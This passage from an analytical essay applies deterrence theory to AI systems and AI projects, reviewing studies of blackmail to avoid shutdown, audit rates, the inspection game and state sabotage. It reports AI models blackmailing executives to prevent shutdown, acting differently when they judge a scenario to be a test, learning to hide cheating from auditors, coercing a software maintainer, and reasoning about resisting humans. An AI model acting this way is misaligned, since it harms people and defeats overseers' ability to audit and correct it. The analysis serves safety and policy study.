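After defecting, Claude was more likely to cooperate if it had apologised, and cooperated only 41 per cent of the time if it had not. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49 per cent of the time when it had apologised and 94 per cent when it had not. Mistral also often apologised after being exploited. The models chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising caused the difference.

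Gemini's behaviour resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which the offender cooperates while the victim retaliates once. But each trial ended after this one choice, so it is unknown whether the two copies would then have returned to cooperation.

Whether the victims forgave too readily depends on the payoffs. In the mildest version, a defection spared the offender 2 penalty points and a retaliation added 8. By the earlier reasoning, a patient victim could forgive up to three-quarters of offences and still deter them, so most of the rates in the table would have been safe. In the harshest version, a defection spared the offender 5 points and a retaliation added 5, so a victim could not forgive any offences and still deter them. The rates in the table combine all versions, so they don't show how well the models adjusted to this difference.

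Ufeoshi and colleagues also let an apologising model offer to take over some of its opponent's penalty. After a one-sided defection, both models cooperated when the offer came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not when it came from Claude or Mistral. The transfer changed only the numbers that the models saw before their last choice, so the result is better evidence of how they respond to an apology with a nominal penalty than of whether they would give up something they needed.

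### Announcements that a model plans to break

A threat is an announcement about a later action, so it matters how often models break their announcements and whether they plan to. Shi and colleagues had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Comparing the three shows whether a model that broke its announcement had planned to do so.

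The rate of broken announcements depended more on the game than on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but 61.9 per cent in one where somebody had to volunteer to accept a smaller reward. Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, broke 98.6 per cent in a game about going to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Where lying was most common, the model had already planned in private to break its word in more than 90 per cent of cases. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in the volunteering game, it had planned to do so only 4.5 per cent of the time. The model generated these plans as text, and they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

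An AI system that breaks an announcement isn't always trying to exploit others. In a game where players split a restaurant bill, groups of GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke almost all of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 group ended up ordering expensive meals, and each member earned 2. The Llama group announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and each member earned 2.99. If the Llama group's announcements are read as threats, its members almost never carried them out, and all of them benefited.

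Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as talk with no consequences. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A threat that one model takes seriously may therefore have no effect on another, and ten rounds may not be enough for the models to learn how to interpret each other.

### How prompts and memory change the results

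Small changes to a prompt can affect behaviour as much as the choice of model. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game, so the experiment did not test retaliation. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times, with a maximum of ten periods per game. When the prompt left the length unknown, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When the prompt stated the ten-period length, every game ended in an attack, as Selten's backward induction predicts.

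Allowing the models to send each other public messages reduced the share of games with an attack from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Each message became visible only in the next period, and nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before any model had received a message. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from telling the models that they could communicate, rather than from the messages themselves. Chupilkin instead attributes the reduction to signalling and reciprocity.

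The amount of history in the prompt also changes what models do. In the apology experiment, Mistral always apologised after being exploited when it saw only the latest round, and all 30 of those trials ended in mutual defection. When the prompt added one invented earlier round, 21.5 per cent of such trials ended in mutual cooperation, almost always because the added round was cooperative. Claude apologised after its own defection in about 70 per cent of trials when the invented history showed that both sides had apologised before, but in only 23 per cent when it showed that only Claude had. A developer who decides how many past rounds a system sees, and how the prompt describes them, therefore also influences how readily it forgives.

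## Deterring AI systems and AI projects

Developers decide what an AI system reads before it acts, so they can include a threat. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether this works. It starts from the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, where a model can try to prevent its own shutdown by threatening an executive. The researchers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The line gave the probability of an audit as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. They tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

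Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose, and the models discussed that probability more often in their written reasoning. Some prompts warned that the engineering team would lose their jobs, and others that the developer would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but the warnings had no consistent effect on their behaviour. This leaves open whether the size of a penalty matters, because the threatened harm fell on others and not on the model making the decision.

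The study varied only what the models were told, so it does not show whether the effect would last once models learned how often audits really happen. The more a developer overstates its audit rate, the sooner a model that remembers its past tasks could detect the false claim. Suppose a developer claims to audit half of all tasks but audits only 1 per cent, and the model begins 95 per cent sure that the claim is true, with the remaining 5 per cent on the lower rate. After ten violations without an audit, its confidence in the claim would be about 2 per cent. If the developer had claimed a rate of 5 per cent, the model would still be 93 per cent confident after ten such violations and 24 per cent confident after 100.

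A stated audit may also work by hinting to a model that it should behave well, rather than by deterring it. In *From 8B to Frontier*, a test of 22 models published in May 2026, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91 per cent of runs by default and in 71 per cent when told that a compliance team would review its actions. A plain instruction not to jeopardize human safety brought the figure down to 9 per cent. The experimenters admit that a model might read the announcement of a review as such a hint. Mentioning a review apparently made leaking more common in another scenario, where DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked confidential documents in 54 per cent of runs by default, 65 per cent when told of a review and 87 per cent when told that nobody would look.

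Five newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI blackmailed in no more than 1 per cent of runs under any instructions, even when told that no human would review their actions, which leaves little for a threat to deter. But these models may have recognized a well-known test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in its written reasoning. Agents also try to coerce people outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes one that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

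### The inspection game

Audits take time and money, so a developer would rather skip them if its models behave well. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. Suppose that a model gains 1 from a violation that nobody audits, loses 4 if an audit catches it, and gets 0 by complying. If the developer audits a share *a* of tasks, a violation is worth

(1 − *a*) − 4*a* = 1 − 5*a*.

The model is indifferent when *a* is 1/5 and complies when *a* is higher. If the loss from being caught rises from 4 to 9, a violation is worth 1 − 10*a*, so an audit rate of 1/10 is enough.

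In equilibrium, a harsher penalty lowers the audit rate but doesn't change how often the model violates. Suppose an audit costs the developer 1 and prevents a violation that would do damage worth 10. If the model violates with probability *v*, skipping the audit loses 10*v* on average, so the developer is indifferent when *v* is 1/10, whatever the model's penalty. If the model violated less often, the developer would stop auditing and the model would start violating again. If it violated more often, the developer would audit everything and the model would stop.

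| Model's loss if caught | Equilibrium audit rate | Equilibrium violation rate | Developer's loss per task | Developer's loss if it can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1 | just over 0.2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | just over 0.1 |

With the milder penalty, the developer spends 0.2 per task on audits and loses 0.8 to violations it misses. With the harsher penalty, it spends 0.1 and loses 0.9, so it is no better off. A developer that could commit to auditing slightly more than one task in five would end the violations and lose only what it spends on audits.

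Such a commitment is hard to keep because audits cost the developer money in every round, even when the threat is believed and the auditors never find anything, so somebody will propose cutting them. In the entry game, by contrast, a threat that everyone believes costs the monopolist nothing, because no entrant appears. But the developer can bind itself in a way the monopolist can't, by letting a program choose at random which tasks to audit or by handing the choice to an outside auditor.

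*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two AI systems that a developer trains together. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. In the paper's general formula, the audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs and the violation rate only on the auditor's. With the numbers used above, raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 100 would cut violations from 10 to 1 per cent. Keeping the reward at 10 but penalising the auditor by 5 for each false alarm would raise violations to 40 per cent. A developer that wants fewer violations but cannot commit to an audit rate should therefore consider what its auditors gain by finding them.

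Two learning systems may never settle at this equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a third program that occasionally changes the rewards of both, aiming to keep the solver honest with few audits. They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with one agent writing code and another checking it. The method reduced hallucinations, meaning confident but wrong solutions, by up to 52 per cent compared with the best alternatives they tried. When they trained a solver alone, it nearly always ended up declining to answer.

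In this experiment, the penalties worked through training, making some answers more likely and others less, so the solver didn't have to understand a threat. The result is therefore better evidence about how to set rewards than about whether a model will believe a warning. The inspection game also leaves out a weakness of training. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a model learned to hide half of its violations from auditors, the developer in the first example would have to audit two in five tasks instead of one in five. If an audit had less than a one-in-five chance of catching a violation, even auditing every task would not deter the model.

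A model can also defeat audits by working out when they take place. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers a principal that cannot punish an AI but can test it on simulations of the real task before deciding whether to deploy it. If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it can behave well in the tests and misbehave once deployed, so the principal learns nothing from the tests. Language models already distinguish tests from real tasks to some extent. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude blackmailed in 55 per cent of cases when it judged the scenario to be real and 6.5 per cent when it judged it to be an evaluation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. In the audit study, Sonnet 4 behaved as well when told it was being evaluated as when told that the probability of an audit was high, while Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed. Audits therefore deter a model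 like Sonnet 4 only if audited tasks look like all the others.

### Why a developer should not bluff

An overstated audit rate is a bluff, and it can deter models that find it credible enough. Suppose a developer audits 5 per cent of tasks but announces 50 per cent. If a model gives the announcement a probability *c* of being true and otherwise expects 5 per cent, it expects an audit rate of 0.05 + 0.45*c*. In the example with a penalty of 4, this exceeds the 1/5 needed for deterrence as long as *c* is above one-third. Without the bluff, deterrence would take four times as many audits.

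In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden explains that an AI system has good reason to doubt whatever its developers tell it, because they control what it remembers and perceives and routinely test it in invented situations. He is mainly concerned with how this doubt affects promises. A developer may want to pay a model to reveal that its goals differ from the developer's, or to stop hiding what it can do, and the model will refuse if it expects not to be paid.

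He proposes three policies, which a developer could combine:

- It should never deceive models about offers of this kind, or stage false ones.
- It should choose a particular string of text and always tell the truth where that string appears, while blocking outside users from typing it.
- It should compensate models later if they helped and lost by it, particularly if somebody had deceived them.

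He would still let developers plant false information about weapons, hide their security measures and stage fake opportunities for misconduct. He thinks developers would keep most of the benefit if they told models that some of what they see is false, without saying which parts. Similarly, a developer can state its true audit rate while keeping secret which tasks it will audit.

Later models may learn a developer's record from their training data, which includes large parts of the internet. If a company makes a public commitment, people will discuss it, and its future models will be trained on those discussions. Finnveden suggests that capable models might recognize the discussions as genuine, because a company could hardly fake so many. Models could also learn this way that a company had broken its word. An entrant sees how a monopolist treated earlier entrants in one industry, whereas a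 new model could begin its first task knowing about every published bluff. That record also includes studies that state fictional audit probabilities.

There is already some record of how developers treat deals with AI models. Researchers once offered Claude a deal if it revealed that it objected to its training, and they kept their main commitments. In an earlier experiment with sleeper agents, models trained to hide harmful behaviour, researchers offered a similar deal but did nothing when a model confessed. Finnveden thinks researchers should stop running experiments like the earlier one. His argument is based on how training works, because nobody has yet measured how much such episodes change what later models believe.

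Finnveden would avoid threatening AI systems altogether and offer them trades instead. But his case for honesty also applies to threats, because a model that has learned to discount a developer's warnings may also discount the developer's promises.

### Threats against a much stronger system

All of this assumes that the developer can still impose the penalty. The autumn 2026 essay *We're all going to die* points out that deterrence requires the capacity to hurt, which is one reason states are easier to deter than terrorist groups. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about bargains. A young AI might agree to share its gains with humanity in return for being allowed to grow. But nobody could punish it for breaking the agreement once it became a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and it probably wouldn't value promises for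 their own sake.

An AI that expects to outgrow its developer's threats is like the chain store in Selten's game, except that it receives threats instead of making them. It knows that after a certain point nobody can retaliate, so it has reason to comply only until then. Its good behaviour under threat is therefore weak evidence about what it will do later. The threat may still be worth making, because delaying bad behaviour gives the developer time to learn what the system is like.

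An alternative is to verify the AI's intentions while it is weak. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, so they avoid the fragility of Tennenholtz's matching programs. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that two superintelligences might bind each other in this way. Humans can't do the same with an AI, because they can't read a young AI well enough to predict what it will decide once it has matured. The AI could offer them tools for checking, but they would have no way to tell whether the tools worked.

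Threatening a system strong enough to resist can also make resistance more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives the conditions under which an AI with its own goals does better by confronting humans than by complying. These conditions depend partly on the AI's discount factor and the probability that humans will shut it down. In a simplified version, an AI earns 1 in every round it runs and has a discount factor of 0.95, so running for ever is worth 20. Compliance is worth about 16.8 if it carries a 1 per cent chance of shutdown after each round, but only about 6.9 if the chance is 10 per cent.

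Let successful resistance be worth 20 and failed resistance 0. The AI then resists only if its chance of success is above 84 per cent in the first case and above 34 per cent in the second. A threat of shutdown deters better if well-behaved systems can expect to keep running. This is Schelling's rule that a threat must come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. Developers make that promise hard to believe when they retire compliant models to make room for new ones.

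Finnveden does not expect any bargain to restrain an AI that is very likely to succeed in taking over, since a company could not offer it nearly as much as it would give up. Threats and promises may be more useful with weaker systems, including those that might help guard against the strongest ones.

### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten the people who run the project rather than the AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will do this and argue that it could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten other targets.

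Unlike the monopolist's price war, which cannot undo the entry that provoked it, sabotage may remove the danger itself, so a state could want to carry it out even if nobody else were watching. By Schelling's definition, a declared intention to sabotage would then be closer to a warning than to a threat. Suppose China believes that an American project has a 30 per cent chance of giving the United States lasting dominance, which China would count as a loss of 100, and that sabotage would stop the project half the time. Sabotage then averts an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. The threat is credible if China expects to lose less than 15 by carrying it out, including from whatever the United States does in return.

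The critics dispute each of these numbers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the chance of dominance is high, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal an American model. They also think sabotage could bring ruinous retaliation. An American policy document of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China saw a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and counted such a war as a loss of 2,000, that risk alone would add 20 to its expected loss from sabotage, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. The United States might then reasonably treat China's threat as a bluff.

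David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, questions whether sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and could go back to the last undamaged one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He concedes that the sample is limited. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

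Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. If finishing is worth *V* to a state, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and then causes a further loss *L*, racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sL* and giving up is worth 0. If *L* is 0, racing is better whenever sabotage might fail. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, *L* must be more than a ninth of *V* to deter the state. If it succeeds half the time, *L* must be more than *V*.

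A wasted investment counts towards *L*, but it is unlikely to be enough if success would bring world dominance. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend to targets outside the AI project. This would shift the threat from deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its plan will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the harm it would suffer outweighs the gains from success. Punishment is more likely to escalate. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares the AI race to two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, one of Schelling's images for a threat that leaves something to chance. A threat of increasingly severe sabotage would also leave something to chance.

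Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the arrangement can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because defending a project against sabotage diverts resources from research, and a state that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also argue that the dangers their critics describe, such as a panicked early strike, come from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps of escalation. This is a fair reply to the charge that their proposal creates the danger. But defending the arrangement as useful even when a rival keeps racing weakens the original claim that it deters, since a rival that has only been slowed has not been deterred.

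Much of the dispute concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where *I* is a fixed cost, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike disarms the other side. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth 1,000 if π is 0.1, but only about 22 if π is 0.9. Secure retaliation keeps the peace by making π small. In the AI race, the loser would have no second strike, because the winner would already dominate it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that their scheme never relied on retaliation, since rivals would act before the project succeeded. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Everything then depends on acting in time.

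### What one unpunished breach would do

Historians disagree about how much a state's earlier retreats influence its rivals. The entry game is a poor guide to this question, because in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium one surrender brings in all the later challengers. If an AI project gave its owner lasting dominance, the loser would face no later challenges in which a reputation could help it. A state would therefore have no reputational reason to sabotage such a project, and would do so only if it wanted to stop the project itself.

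Reputation matters more for the steps leading up to it, each of which may be too small to justify a response. Suppose a project advances in ten steps, each adding 5 to a rival's expected loss, and sabotaging the project would cause the rival a loss of 20. A rival that considers each step separately will never act, although the ten together add 50 to its expected loss. Critics call this salami slicing. A rival that keeps a running total should act at the fifth step, when the total reaches 25. If both sides know this rule, leaving the first four steps unpunished doesn't hurt the rival's reputation, just as letting a small attack pass is harmless in Levine and Ohanian's model when everyone expects a response to a large one. If they don't, the project's owner may take the lack of response to the first four steps as permission and be surprised by the response to the fifth.

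That makes the choice of red line important. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. Progress towards automated research is gradual, and some people think the final stage could be over before a rival noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have that stage lasting months to years. If they are right, a state that missed the first breach could still respond while the breach continued, but it might not get another chance if the final stage takes days or weeks.

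Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying where the line lies, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may never have wanted to attack the grid. A vague line also makes it harder for a rival to know which step will bring a response.

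A state must also detect a breach before it can respond to it. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to respond to breaches that only inspections would reveal. He would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe, though this would also delay some harmless uses of AI.

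Covert sabotage hides both the breach and the response. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a project's owner can fear sabotage without knowing who would be behind it. But other states can't tell whether a project was sabotaged or had an accident, or whether a rival ignored a breach or punished it secretly. Secret punishment therefore does little for a state's reputation, and the state may eventually have to act visibly.

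By September 2026, no such threat had visibly restrained the United States. When asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) cites the prediction of sabotage as an argument against this policy. The lack of known attacks on data centres despite open racing could mean that rivals lack the will to attack, or that they don't yet believe the project is close enough to be worth the risk.

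### Reassurance and resilience

A state can also reduce the danger by giving its rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to destroy other states' sovereignty. As with threats, the difficulty is that the promise must hold when the state would gain a lot by breaking it. An aggressive government could make the promise and break it once it was dominant. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose office. Fear of a bad reputation would not restrain a dominant state for long, because it would no longer depend on other states' trust.

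The promise can be less convincing if the rival is already uncertain about the threat. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring lasting dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use its position to destroy China's independence. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If China would start a preventive war only at a risk above 8 per cent, the United States could deter it by lowering the 40 per cent to 30, which makes the overall risk 7.5 per cent.

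Some researchers at the RAND Corporation recommend resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and warn that protecting them too heavily could look like an escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends deterrence by sabotage, shares this worry, because if projects became immune to cyberattack and covert interference, they could be threatened only with missiles.

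The effect of resilience depends on what a state protects. In the earlier example, sabotage averted an expected loss of 15. If China improved its own defences until its loss from American dominance fell from 100 to 40, its expected loss from leaving the project alone would fall from 30 to 12, and sabotage would avert only 6. If the United States instead hardened its data centres until sabotage succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, sabotage would again avert only 6, but China's expected loss from leaving the project alone would still be 30, giving it strong reason to look for a more destructive way to stop the project.
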